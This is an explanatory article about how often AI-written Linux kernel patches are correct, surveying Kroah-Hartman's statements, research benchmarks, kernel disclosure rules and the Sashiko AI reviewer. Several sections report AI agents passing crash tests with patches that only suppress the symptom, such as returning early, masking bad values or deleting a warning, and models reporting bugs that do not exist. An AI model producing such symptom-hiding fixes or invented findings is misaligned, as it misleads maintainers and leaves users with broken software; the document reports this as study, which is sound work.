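let buf = KVec::<u8>::with_capacity(4096, GFP_KERNEL)?;
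let reg = register_demo(&buf)?;
```

Each question mark means "if this failed, stop here and return the error". When the function stops, Rust frees `buf` automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to. If the programmer leaves out the second question mark, `reg` holds a result that may be an error, and later code that needs an actual registration will not compile. The wrong patch has no direct equivalent in ordinary Rust either, because the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that tries to free it twice.

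Similarly, a programmer working in the kernel's Rust code can reach lock-protected data only by taking the lock, and Rust releases the lock automatically afterward. That would have prevented the Xen bug but not the timekeeping bug, because the compiler does not track which locks may sleep.

Kroah-Hartman told the audience that these properties would remove 60% of the kernel's bugs. He seems to have been estimating from experience, as Slashdot quotes no count behind the number. *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports a separate, larger figure from the same talk. That figure refers to a proposal, still in development, to mark all data from user programs and hardware as untrusted until the kernel has checked it. In C, such data looks like any other once it is inside the kernel. The bounds-check and printer bugs both came from trusting outside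 data, so they fit this proposal better than the 60% estimate.

Kroah-Hartman does not think Rust solves every problem. LWN's *Quotes of the week* includes his announcement of the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel. The bug could cause a crash, but it did not let an attacker exploit the memory corruption. The team issued 159 CVEs for C code the same day, though that comparison makes Rust look better than it should because the kernel contains far more C. A reader's comment under Slashdot's summary quotes another of his examples, an early Rust component that draws a QR code when the kernel crashes. It received a buffer and the buffer's size but never checked the size, so it could write past the end.

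Other readers asked why anyone would need Rust if an LLM can find the mistakes in C. One answer in the thread was that an LLM may miss a bug on the first run and find it on the second, so nobody knows when to stop running it. The Rust compiler applies its rules to every line each time, but only to code written in Rust. Kroah-Hartman wants developers to use Rust for new work and leave existing C code alone unless they maintain it, so old C drivers will keep their faulty error paths until a person or a tool finds them.

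## What makes a kernel patch correct

A patch can be right by one test and wrong by another. Published success rates for AI-written kernel patches run from almost zero to more than 80%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted as success. From weakest to strongest, the usual tests are:

1. The patch applies to the source code, and the kernel still compiles.
2. It stops the crash, so a reproducer no longer triggers the bug.
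3. It removes the cause of the bug and not only the symptom.
4. It changes nothing else that worked before.
5. A maintainer accepts it.
6. It lasts, so nobody later has to revert or repair it.

The order is only approximate, because maintainers sometimes accept faulty patches and leave good ones unanswered.

A successful build is weak evidence that a patch is correct. The patch with the extra `kfree()` in the invented driver compiles but corrupts memory. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) gave six recent kernel bugs to a coding agent running Claude. Five of its patches compiled, but only one fixed its bug.

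Researchers can automate the crash test by building the patched kernel, running the reproducer and waiting to see whether it crashes. But many kernel bugs depend on timing, so a kernel that still has the bug may get through a single run without crashing. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of their reproducers did not trigger the bug every time, so they ran each patched kernel on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. kGym, an older system, had a 5.38% success rate when its developers tested it using one machine, but only 1.4% under the stricter test.

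A patch can also stop the crash without fixing the bug. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai et al., 2026) describes three ways AI agents do this. Some patches return early, so the kernel never reaches the faulty code. Others replace a bad value with a harmless one and continue, which hides the error from the rest of the kernel. Still others prevent the crash but leave related data inconsistent.

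Testing whether a patch removes the cause of a bug and leaves everything else alone is much harder. No test suite covers all of the kernel's behaviour, and many of its rules about locking and freeing memory exist only as habits among developers. Researchers therefore usually compare the AI patch with the fix that developers merged, but a bug can have several good fixes. In one case, a driver for Wacom drawing tablets crashed when a device gave a packet length of zero. The AI agent's patch was fine, even though it put the missing check in a different function from the developers' fix and returned a different error code.

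Whether a maintainer accepts a patch depends on much besides the code. *Learning From Developers* (2026) sampled 100 threads a year from the kernel's memory-management mailing list. In every year from 2015 to 2025, more than half of the patches got no reply, so silence is not evidence that a patch is wrong. Among 1,099 bug fixes that went through several versions, Bai and Zhang found problems with the changelog slightly more often (27.4%) than problems with correctness (25.4%). Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that anybody ran the patch. Among fixes to code more than 180 days old, Beale found a "Tested-by" line on only 11.8% of those from April to September 2025, and on 6.9% a year later. Developers may test without recording it, so the true shares of tested fixes are probably higher.

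### What "right" probably meant in March

Kroah-Hartman called a third of the patches wrong even though they pointed to real problems, so he was judging each fix against its problem. When he called the others correct, he almost certainly meant more than that they compiled. He cannot have meant that maintainers had accepted them or that they had lasted in the kernel, because they had just come from the tool and still needed human work. He probably had no crash test for most of them, since a missing error check found by reading code usually comes without a reproducer.

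Kroah-Hartman most likely meant that a right patch removed the cause of the problem and, as far as he could see, did no harm. An expert reading a patch will notice a bad line in it but can easily miss a side effect in distant code or on unusual hardware, so some of the 40 patches might have failed a closer check. His test was also more lenient than the researchers' in another way, and fairer, because he had no official fix to compare with and so no reason to reject a patch for solving the problem differently.

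### Patches that stop the crash

The closest published equivalent to Kroah-Hartman's judgement is a hand check by Shehada and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside. They built a test system, RGym, and collected 143 memory bugs from syzbot, Google's service that continuously fuzzes the kernel. Their simplest agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, stopped the crash for 21.67% of the bugs in one attempt. With up to three attempts and a summary of each failure, it stopped the crash for 37.76%.

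They then picked 31 of the crash-stopping GPT-4o patches at random and compared them with the developers' fixes. They found 10 plausibly correct, meaning they did the same thing as the developers' fix. Of the other 21, about two-thirds of the sample, 7 were helpful, meaning they changed the right functions but did not properly deal with the cause, and 14 were wrong, with little or nothing in common with the developers' fix.

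Shehada and colleagues point out that the breakdown of their results resembles that of CrashFixer, a more elaborate and far more expensive agent. They report that 32.91% of CrashFixer's patches were plausible, 15.18% helpful and 51.89% incorrect, compared with 32%, 23% and 45% of their own. The CrashFixer paper, now titled *kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), lists the underlying counts as 26, 12 and 41 out of 79 patches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those patches after the researchers told it which file to repair.

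The two groups define "helpful" differently, so the match is looser than it looks. For Mathai and colleagues, a helpful patch does target the cause of the bug but is not equivalent to the developers' fix. One example concerned symbolic links with a negative size in the EROFS file system. The agent's patch detected the bad size, as the developers' fix did, but returned an error instead of letting the kernel handle the link in its usual way. The patches they call incorrect stop the crash by changing or removing something the kernel needs. In one case, the bug triggered an internal warning, and the agent deleted the warning, whereas the developers had added the missing case to the code that led to it.

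Both hand checks also exclude bugs for which the agent could not stop the crash. RGym's simplest agent stopped about 31 of 143 crashes, and 8 of the 26 of its patches that were checked were plausible. If that share holds for all 31, the agent properly fixed about 7% of the bugs. CrashFixer's 26 plausible patches came from a set of up to 117 bugs, which gives a rate of roughly 22%. Kroah-Hartman counted everything his tool returned, so his 67% should be compared with these lower percentages, at least when comparing the share of attempts that succeeded.

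Huang and colleagues tested newer models on a larger set of 534 bugs that syzbot reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, stopping 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of its patches matched the developers' fix. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decided each match by a majority of nine votes. To match, a patch needed the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, though variable names could differ. Huang and colleagues explain that a valid patch must stop the crash, but that stopping it isn't enough to make a patch valid. Matching the developers' fix is enough, but a valid patch can also differ from it. The share of Opus's patches that were valid is therefore between about 20% and 74%.

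The March figure falls inside that range, but the hand checks suggest the true rate for these bugs is nearer the bottom. If the CrashFixer shares applied to Opus 4.5, it would have fixed between 24% and 36% of the bugs, depending on whether the helpful patches count. It may well have done better, since it is a later model.

Another of their experiments shows why the crash test alone is a poor guide. When they let an agent running Gemini 3 Pro test its patches against the reproducer, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developers' fix stayed at 15%. The researchers attribute part of the gain to patches that merely suppressed the crash.

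### Eighty hard crashes

Bai, She and colleagues (2026) found a much lower success rate in *SoK*, a September survey of how developers find and fix kernel bugs. In their own experiment on 80 hard crashes, no AI method repaired more than five, or 6%.

The researchers started with 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and kept only the crashes where developers had revised their first fix. They then tried thirteen set-ups, from a single prompt to full agents. Two AI judges decided whether each patch addressed the same cause as the merged fix, and two of the researchers settled disagreements. In a separate check of 100 patches, the researchers agreed with the judges 89% of the time.

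CrashFixer repaired the most crashes, with five. An agent running OpenAI's Codex 5.6 repaired four and one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repaired three, both at high reasoning effort. RGym's two agents repaired two and four. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, repaired at most one.

The models were much better at finding the right file than at fixing the bug. Without hints, the various methods edited at least one correct file for 55–66% of the crashes, though only 14% of the patches changed exactly the right functions. When the researchers used kGym's method and told the model which files to change, it repaired none of the 80 crashes. When they also named the functions, it repaired two. Bai and colleagues conclude that the hard part is writing a correct fix, not locating the bug. A patch in the right file could still be of some use to a developer, and the judges rated another 17 to 20 patches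 from each of the three leading agents as partial repairs.

The agents in this experiment could not compile their patches or run the reproducer. Bai and colleagues admit this may have limited some of them, though how much is unclear. In the test by Huang and colleagues, patches written with that kind of feedback stopped more crashes, but no more of them were equivalent to the developers' patches.

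The choice of bugs matters more. The developers' first patch for each of the 80 bugs needed another version, so if success means acceptance without changes, none of those first patches succeeded.

### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the first project of its new research team. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". In the study, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities that had come to light between March and May. Only one, known as Copy Fail, is in the Linux kernel, where it lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. The others are in the Chrome browser, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ message broker, and two AI products, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

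The researchers collected 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The results for the other 6,080 appear in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

- 26.0% closed the hole cleanly.
- 20.1% closed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
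- 53.9% left the hole open, added a new one, or did both.

1Password had expected a success rate above 67%, but the researchers had made the task hard on purpose. They chose only vulnerabilities whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. They also put false information in some of the prompts, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the bug. The clean rate was 31% with correct information about the vulnerability and its fix, and 15% with false information. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted recent vulnerabilities so that the models could not have learned the answers in training.

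The grading is the weakest part of the study. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on a personal blog that is extremely hostile to the company, highlights the paper's own disclosures about the grading. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the study's only kernel bug, the official fix used as the answer key contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel maintainers corrected one commit later. Of the 783 AI patches for this bug, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. The published results therefore overstated how well the models did on Copy Fail.

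1Password is a security company, so it benefits commercially when people worry about unsafe patches. But it has released its software and all the patches, so others can check the grades. Its 26% is best read as a rough figure for difficult repairs across several kinds of software, with little bearing on simple kernel bugs.

### How all these rates can be true

The studies and the March figure answer different questions, and four differences between them account for most of the gap.

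The bugs in March were easier. Kroah-Hartman described simple error conditions, where the evidence is often within one function. A crash report from syzbot describes the symptom, but the cause may be elsewhere. Bai and Zhang found that developers fixed only 3.1% of such bugs in the function that crashed. They give the example of a warning in HFS+, an old Apple file system, where the final two-line fix took five versions of the patch, 32 review messages and more than three years of discussion.

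Who chose the bugs also matters. In the studies, researchers gave the model a fixed list, and every bug it could not fix counted against it. In March the tool made its own list, so the bugs it missed did not lower its score.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose some code contains 100 simple bugs and 900 hard ones, and a model can fix 75% of the simple bugs and 6% of the hard ones. Asked to find and fix problems, it submits patches for 53 simple bugs and 7 hard ones. About 40 of the 60 patches will be correct, or 67%. With the same model, code and definition of success, a researcher who draws bugs at random will measure a success rate of about 13%, and one who tests only hard bugs will measure 6%.

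The models came from different generations. With the same simple agent and 143 bugs, Shehada and colleagues stopped 22% of the crashes using GPT-4o and 43% using the later GPT-5 Thinking. Kroah-Hartman presumably used something newer than GPT-4o in March 2026, so the RGym hand check probably understates what his tool could do. But an older model cannot explain the gap on the 80 hard crashes, where the researchers used Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, both almost certainly newer than his model. Difficulty and selection must explain most of it.

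Finally, the tests differ in strictness. Each study reports enough detail to show what happens to its own success rate under a looser definition:

| Study | Strict definition | Rate | Looser definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehada and colleagues, GPT-4o | Plausibly correct | 32% | Plausible or helpful | 55% |
| Mathai and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Equivalent to the developers' fix | 33% | Plausible or helpful | 48% |
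| Huang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 | Matches the developers' fix | 20% | Stops the crash | 74% |
| Bai and colleagues, CrashFixer | Repairs the cause | 6% | Full or partial repair | 31% |
| 1Password, both models | Closes the hole, changes nothing else | 26% | Closes the hole, adds no new one | 46% |

The first two rows cover only patches that had already stopped a crash. Kroah-Hartman's test was probably stricter than the loose definition, because he would have rejected a patch that merely hid the problem. It was probably looser than the strict one, because he would not have required a patch to match another fix.

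Bai and Zhang's Claude agent also repaired more bugs when they gave it notes on how developers had fixed similar ones: four of the six, instead of one. Adding advice from a small model trained on past reviews raised this to five. Six bugs are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits Kroah-Hartman's description of the tools as pattern matchers, which should do best with a good pattern to follow.

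### How often developers' own fixes fail

People also get kernel fixes wrong, although nobody has counted their failures the way Kroah-Hartman counted the tool's. The nearest equivalent is how often developers have to revise a patch before a maintainer accepts it. Of the 5,252 syzbot fixes whose history Bai and colleagues could reconstruct, 21% needed at least two versions.

Many of those revisions had nothing to do with faulty code. If Bai and Zhang's shares apply, correctness problems led to revisions in about 5% of all fixes. Adding race conditions and incomplete fixes brings the total to at most 12%, since one patch can have several problems. The numbers are rough because the researchers sorted the review comments by keyword, and they cover only fixes that developers eventually merged.

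Other faults come to light after a patch is in the kernel. When developers repair an earlier change, they usually name it in a "Fixes:" line, which lets researchers count the repairs. Beale found that each fix from 2018 to 2023 attracted an average of 0.076 further fixes within two years, or about one for every 13. Longer patches needed more. For a patch that adds or deletes *s* lines in total, the expected number is roughly

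0.004 + 0.013 × *s*^0.7

This gives about 2 further fixes per 100 two-line patches, 5 or 6 per 100 seven-line patches (the typical length of a kernel security fix), and 20 per 100 fifty-line patches. The real number of faulty fixes is higher, because these figures include only faults that somebody noticed and linked to the original patch.

Studies that examined fixes directly have found more errors. Beale cites Yin and colleagues, who judged 15–24% of a sample of fixes to large operating systems to be incorrect. Li and Paxson estimated that 7% of security fixes in open-source projects were incomplete and 5% did new damage. Bai and colleagues found that at least 4.1% of the fixes for the syzbot bugs repaired another fix in the same collection.

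A tool that gets a third of its patches wrong does worse than kernel developers by any of these measures. The comparison is unfair, however, because most of the human figures describe patches that had already passed review, while the tool's 60 patches were first drafts.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) came closer to a like-for-like comparison, though with Python projects instead of the kernel. They looked for new vulnerabilities in patches that people and AI models had written for the same issues. Across more than 20,000 issues, Meta's Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities and the developers introduced 12. On a smaller set of about 2,300 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two. The human patches had again been through review, and these counts don't show whether the patches worked.

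In the third quarter of 2026, about 30% of fixes to older kernel code declared AI help. Yet early evidence from Beale shows that new security fixes are getting fewer quick repairs. The average number within 90 days fell from 0.044 in 2025 to 0.025 for fixes made between May and August 2026. The new fixes may be better, or they may deal with easier bugs. Developers may also be too busy with old code to notice faults in the new patches, in which case the repairs should catch up within a year or two.

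## From a right patch to a usable one

About 40 of the 60 patches fixed their problems correctly, but somebody had to finish them before they could enter the kernel. According to the passage that Slashdot reproduces, the working patches "still needed human cleanup, better changelogs, and integration work", though they were "far from useless". Retellings of the March figure often describe this two-thirds as ready to use, which the published account contradicts. Kroah-Hartman has not disclosed how many, if any, could have gone in unchanged.

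The mistake is understandable, because the same article says AI could already generate "dozens of usable patches today" for simple error conditions. Forty is a few dozen, so the quote probably refers to the same patches, and "usable" most likely means good enough to be worth finishing.

### The work that remained

The article doesn't explain the cleanup, changelogs and integration work, but kernel developers would understand all three in much the same way.

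Cleanup makes new code fit the code around it. An LLM may add a comment that repeats the next line, print an error message that the kernel already prints, or check for something that cannot happen. These additions don't make a patch wrong, but the maintainer will have to read and change that code long after the contributor has moved on, and every needless line makes that work a little harder.

A changelog stays with the patch permanently. When a line causes trouble years later, developers read the changelog of the patch that added it to learn what its author intended. A model that has seen only the code can easily describe what a patch changes, but the reader can see that anyway. The model will have a harder time explaining who would run into the bug and how badly it would affect them. The maintainer needs that information to judge how urgent the fix is, and the stable team needs it to decide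 whether older kernels should get the fix.

Integration means fitting the patch in with everyone else's work. The maintainer's tree may have changed since the version the tool read, and a maintainer can't test or merge a patch that no longer applies to the current code. Somebody may already have fixed the bug there. If the 60 problems were in several parts of the kernel, someone also had to sort the patches by maintainer, merge duplicates and split any patch that did two things.

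### One patch on its way in

The right patch for the invented driver shows how much work this takes. Suppose an LLM wrote its seven changed lines and a developer wants to submit them.

The developer first confirms the bug by starting a virtual machine with two devices that claim the same name. The second registration fails, yet the kernel lists the second device as working. This test is also a reproducer. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells AI tools to attempt a reproducer for every nontrivial bug and warns that maintainers may ignore a report without one.

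The developer next builds and tests the patch. It must not cause new compiler warnings, and it must pass `checkpatch.pl`, a script that looks for common mistakes in patches. The developer then repeats the experiment with KASAN, the kernel's memory error detector, enabled. The driver should now reject the second device, and KASAN should report no errors. With the wrong version of the patch, the one with the extra `kfree(d)`, KASAN would report an invalid free in this test but not in a test with a single device.

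The tool's own changelog might be "Improve error handling in demo_probe() for better robustness", which would suit thousands of patches. The developer replaces it:

```
demo: handle misc_register() failure in probe

demo_probe() ignores the result of misc_register(). If another
device already uses the name, probe reports success although
the new device has no file in /dev. Removing the driver then
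unregisters a device that was never registered.

Return the error. Free the buffer first, because the remove
function does not run after a failed probe.

Fixes: 0123456789ab ("demo: add driver")
Signed-off-by: A. Developer <address>
```

A developer can easily name the wrong commit in the "Fixes:" line. The last commit to touch the faulty line of code may only have renamed a variable. If the developer named that commit, the bug would look newer than it is, and the stable team might leave older kernels unfixed.

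The developer also tells reviewers that an LLM found the bug and wrote the code, and describes the test. In a series of patches, this information goes in the cover letter, the introductory e-mail. For a single patch, which usually has no cover letter, the developer can put it below a line of three dashes, where Git leaves it out of the permanent record.

The "Signed-off-by" line has to come from a person, because it is a legal certification. The script `get_maintainer.pl` then lists the people and mailing lists that should receive the patch.

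Suppose the maintainer replies, "Why not allocate the buffer with `devm_kmalloc()`, so that the kernel frees it automatically?" A developer who knows the driver can answer that its removal function already frees the buffer, so changing only the allocation would free the memory twice. The developer might offer to convert both places in a later patch and keep this one small for the stable trees. Someone who doesn't know the driver might paste the question into the LLM and send back a new patch with that bug.

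Kernel developers worried about such exchanges before the March experiment. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, reports that David Hildenbrand expected to meet contributors who would pass his questions to the LLM because they couldn't explain the code themselves. Al Viro, another longtime developer, said that for any patch "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". Without such a person, the maintainer who accepts the patch has to deal with its later problems alone.

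All this takes much more work than typing seven lines, and Kroah-Hartman had about 40 correct patches that needed it. The tool had saved him the searching and most of the coding.

### The rules on AI-written patches

Contributors may use AI to write kernel code, but a human must review, sign and take full responsibility for all of it. The AI tool must not add a "Signed-off-by" line or send anything itself. The project still expects contributors to tell reviewers about the tools they used, although it has dropped the special tag for this.

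The Linux kernel documentation also sets out a procedure for AI tools that look for bugs, which was not in the first version of the page. The tool must read the kernel's process documents in full, not just search them for keywords. It must write a fix for each bug, which the general guide to security reports leaves optional. If a fix fails its test, the tool must drop it and try another. It must also state what it could not build, test or reproduce, because "maintainers currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

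Kroah-Hartman probably asked for little of this in his "really stupid" prompt, and he counted everything that came back. A tool that followed the procedure would throw away some of its wrong patches before anyone saw them, so a larger share of the rest should be right.

The rules grew out of an argument in the summer of 2025. In a June talk, kernel developer Sasha Levin said that an LLM had written one of his patches, which surprised even the maintainer who had accepted it. Gilbert (2025), in *docs*, then proposed a "Generated-by" tag for any patch written largely by a tool. The tag would also cover older tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites code according to a script. Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" tag.

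Some developers thought this was premature, according to Corbet. Vlastimil Babka feared that instructions for AI tools would look like an official welcome for AI patches before the project had agreed on rules for people. Kees Cook opposed a ban as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the rules said, so he wanted to encourage them to be open about it. Most developers who discussed disclosure wanted it in the patch itself. If a tool was later found to make a particular mistake or copy copyrighted code, developers could then find all its patches.

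At the Maintainers Summit that December, the developers agreed that humans should be accountable for submissions, that AI use should be disclosed, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that Levin promised to write this down but did not promise to enforce it. His document appeared in Linux 7.0 and introduced the Assisted-by tag.

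*Documentation* is a draft of a companion text that covers all tools, not only AI. Hansen posted it on 6 January 2026 on behalf of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers that advises the Linux Foundation, and Kroah-Hartman was among its reviewers. Under the draft, contributors should understand their entire submission and name the tools they used, the parts those tools affected and the tests. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them. By that standard, Kroah-Hartman would have had to publish his March prompt if he had submitted the patches. The draft exempts spelling corrections, code completion and mechanical renaming.

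Maintainers keep a lot of freedom under the draft. They may treat a tool-made patch like any other, give it extra scrutiny or a lower priority, suggest a better prompt, or reject it outright. (Kroah-Hartman later used this freedom to refuse nearly all LLM patches for staging.)

Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, thought the draft missed the main danger, which was that people without expertise could now produce and send a whole patch series, something earlier tools had never let them do. He wanted the text to say so, and to let maintainers dismiss suspected slop without the explanation that is otherwise expected in kernel development. Hansen replied that the existing rules were working for now, but conceded that this "could change any day". Stoakes pointed out that the memory-management maintainers merge patches unless somebody objects, so a sudden flood could do real harm there.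 Hansen posted a newer version after this exchange.

### The short life of the Assisted-by tag

The tag originally named both the tool and the exact model. By July 2026, some developers wanted to drop it because many contributors ignored it and it gave AI companies free advertising. Kroah-Hartman defended it, and Koolstra (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes his answer to the advertising complaint: "Who cares, make up a name, all I want is the 'signal'". He had already done this with the clanker tags.

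Christian Brauner suggested a compromise: shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, asked other developers whether this change would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting the tags before applying patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that a contributor could add notes such as "design, codegen, tests", which would have made the tag less ambiguous. The documentation adopted the short form without the notes.

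It lasted only until October, when Levin himself proposed removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he did so because many contributors didn't know about the tag and others left it out on purpose, so maintainers could conclude nothing from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them, while Torvalds argued that it matters whether developers understand what they are doing, not which tools they use.

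Levin's proposal left the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged, and they still call for openness, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) goes too far. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", but that they want this information in the cover letter instead of the changelog. Ryabitsev suggested the same thing in 2025.

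LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI wrote a faulty line. That is fair, although the tag covered too few AI patches to settle this reliably. LPAR also argues that US law doesn't protect AI-generated text, so hiding which lines are AI-generated could make the kernel's licence unenforceable. This seems exaggerated, since people wrote most of the kernel before LLMs existed and their copyright doesn't depend on how later contributors label their patches.

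### AI as a reviewer

The March figure measures how well AI wrote patches, but writing patches was not AI's main use in the kernel at the time. Kroah-Hartman said there were some AI-written patches, including a few for new features, "but we're seeing AI mostly being used in the review". Code written by AI may end up on people's machines, whereas a maintainer can ignore a mistaken review comment, though reading it still takes time.

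The best-known AI reviewer is Sashiko, which reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Gushchin (2026) announced it in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* on 17 March, nine days before the Register interview. At the time, it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google paid for the computing. Gushchin's team had written most of Sashiko with an AI coding tool.

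When someone posts a patch, Sashiko collects it from the list and has the model examine it in several stages, which the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* compares to a team of specialists. One stage might consider the overall design, while others look for security holes, memory that the code never frees, or faults that appear when two pieces of code run at once. The model follows a set of written instructions for each part of the kernel. Chris Mason began these instructions, and they can include local rules that an outsider might not know. Sashiko sends its comments to developers and maintainers but does not decide whether the patch goes in.

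Sashiko detected 53.6% of known bugs in the project's own test. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* quotes Gushchin as saying that the bugs came from recent "Fixes:" tags, without any filtering. Human reviewers had missed all of them. The test left out the bugs that people had caught, and Sashiko may miss some of those, so the test cannot show whether Sashiko is better than people.

The estimate that fewer than 20% of its findings are false is less certain. The article *Sashiko* quotes the developers as saying that most of these cases are "a gray zone". For example, a comment might describe a failure that is possible in theory but that no real device would cause. Two maintainers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a false finding, so the rate depends partly on who checks the findings.

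Sashiko's 53.6% is the share of faults it caught, while Kroah-Hartman's 67% is the share of patches that were right, so the two should not be compared. But a reviewer could improve an author's results. If Sashiko had checked the 60 patches and caught the 20 wrong ones at the rate in its test, it would have flagged about 11 of them, leaving 40 right patches and 9 wrong ones, or 82% right. This assumes that nobody dropped a right patch because of a false finding, and that faults in AI patches are about as hard to spot as the ones in the test.

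Developers have since tried checking one model's comments against another's. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes an August message from networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski about a budget for using Meta's LLMs. The reviewers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. According to Posch, the budget also covers writing and editing changelogs, so LLMs may take over some of the work that people still had to do on the March patches.

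## Kroah-Hartman's later error rates

Kroah-Hartman gave three more error rates for LLMs over a little more than two weeks in the summer of 2026. The table lists them with the March figure and the rate from the OpenSSF podcast.

| Date (2026) | Occasion | Wording | What he counted | What "wrong" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Register interview | About two-thirds right; the rest still pointed to a "relatively real problem" | 60 patches from one prompt | A bad fix for a fairly real problem |
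| Spring | OpenSSF podcast | About two-thirds right | A local model's patches for bugs that other people had reported | A bad fix for a reported bug |
| 26 July | Reply to a contributor | "only 2/3 of the patches they create are proper" | LLM patches, "on average" | Not "proper", which he did not define |
| 3 August | Notice about staging | At least 1/3 of results "flat out wrong or harmful" | Results of LLM searches for security bugs in the kernel | Probably false findings as well as wrong patches |
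| 11 August | Talk in South Korea | "Best" models "still wrong ¼ the time" | Not stated | Not defined |

### The July reply

The July statement is the most comparable to the March figure because it is also about patches. Kroah-Hartman made it in the exchange over the three LLM-written fixes for a USB driver, for which the contributor named the model as Claude Opus 5. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that only two-thirds of LLM patches were proper and that, after a first look at one of the three, "those odds are still in play here".

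A series of patches is less likely to be entirely right than a single patch. If each patch in a series of three has a two-thirds chance of being right, and the chances are independent, all three will be right about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

He did not explain which patches went into his average. It could cover other people's submissions, his own experiments or both, and some senders had presumably tested their patches and discarded the failures. That mixture is unlikely to have had the same success rate as one unfiltered batch in March. More likely, he was repeating two-thirds as a rule of thumb. If so, the July reply is weak evidence for the number, though it shows that four months of newer models had not changed his mind.

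### The August notice

On 3 August Kroah-Hartman posted a notice to the kernel mailing lists about staging and linked to it on social media (gregkh 2026). A reply there quotes the passage on errors. He wrote that LLMs had become very good at finding suspected security issues in kernel code, but that at least a third of their results were wrong or harmful "even with the best of the current and next generation tools". "Next generation" suggests that he had tried models before their general release, but he names none in the passage.

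"Results" could mean findings, since the previous sentence is about finding problems. "Harmful" seems to describe patches, though, because a false finding cannot damage the kernel until somebody acts on it. A Russian news item by unclestephen (2026), *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи*, covers both meanings. In its paraphrase, at least a third of the problems that LLMs find turn out to be mistaken or lead to harmful changes. On that reading, a result is a finding together with its patch, like the pairs in March, and either could be bad.

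This makes the two figures hard to compare. Suppose that a share *f* of the findings are false, and that a share *w* of the patches for real problems are wrong. The share of results that fail is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *w*

In March *f* was close to zero and *w* was about a third, so about a third of the results failed. If a quarter of the findings were false, a *w* of one-ninth would give the same total. Both tools would be "a third wrong", but the second would be much worse at finding bugs and much better at fixing them.

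### The slide from South Korea

Kroah-Hartman gave his lowest figure in the slides for the Open Source Summit in South Korea, where he wrote under the heading "The bots lie" that the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. On separate slides, he complained about long changelogs and needless comments, so he probably did not count those as errors.

A link below the figure points to a mailing-list message that Kroah-Hartman apparently sent on 14 July, since its identifier begins with 20260714 and that of his 3 August notice begins with 20260803. He gave a keynote with the same title as the slides at a networking conference that was under way that day. Searches have not found the text of the message. It may contain a count or only one example of a model's mistake, and without it there is no way to know what the quarter measured.

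Samuel (2026) gives a fuller account of the talk in French, in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, and reports that in a quarter to a third of cases, even the best models claim a bug where there is none. These false findings would fit the heading about lying. However, Samuel wrote this three weeks after the talk, and the term "false positives" may be Samuel's own.

According to Samuel, telling real bugs from invented ones takes great skill with the code, and the kernel developers filter reports by also asking for a patch. An LLM can write a patch for an invented bug too, so the request probably helps most when the sender also has to test the patch. A test can't show that a patch fixes a bug that doesn't exist.

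### Whether the statements conflict

The three statements that are clearly about patches agree with one another, but the notice and the slide seem to conflict. Both are about the best models and they are eight days apart, yet one gives a figure of "at least a third" and the other gives a quarter. If Kroah-Hartman was counting the same thing both times, one of the figures is wrong.

The range in Samuel's account suggests a simple explanation for the different figures. Kroah-Hartman may think of the error rate as between a quarter and a third and quote whichever end comes to mind. The two figures may also measure different things. If the slide's figure includes only false findings and the notice's also includes wrong patches for real bugs, the notice's figure should be higher.

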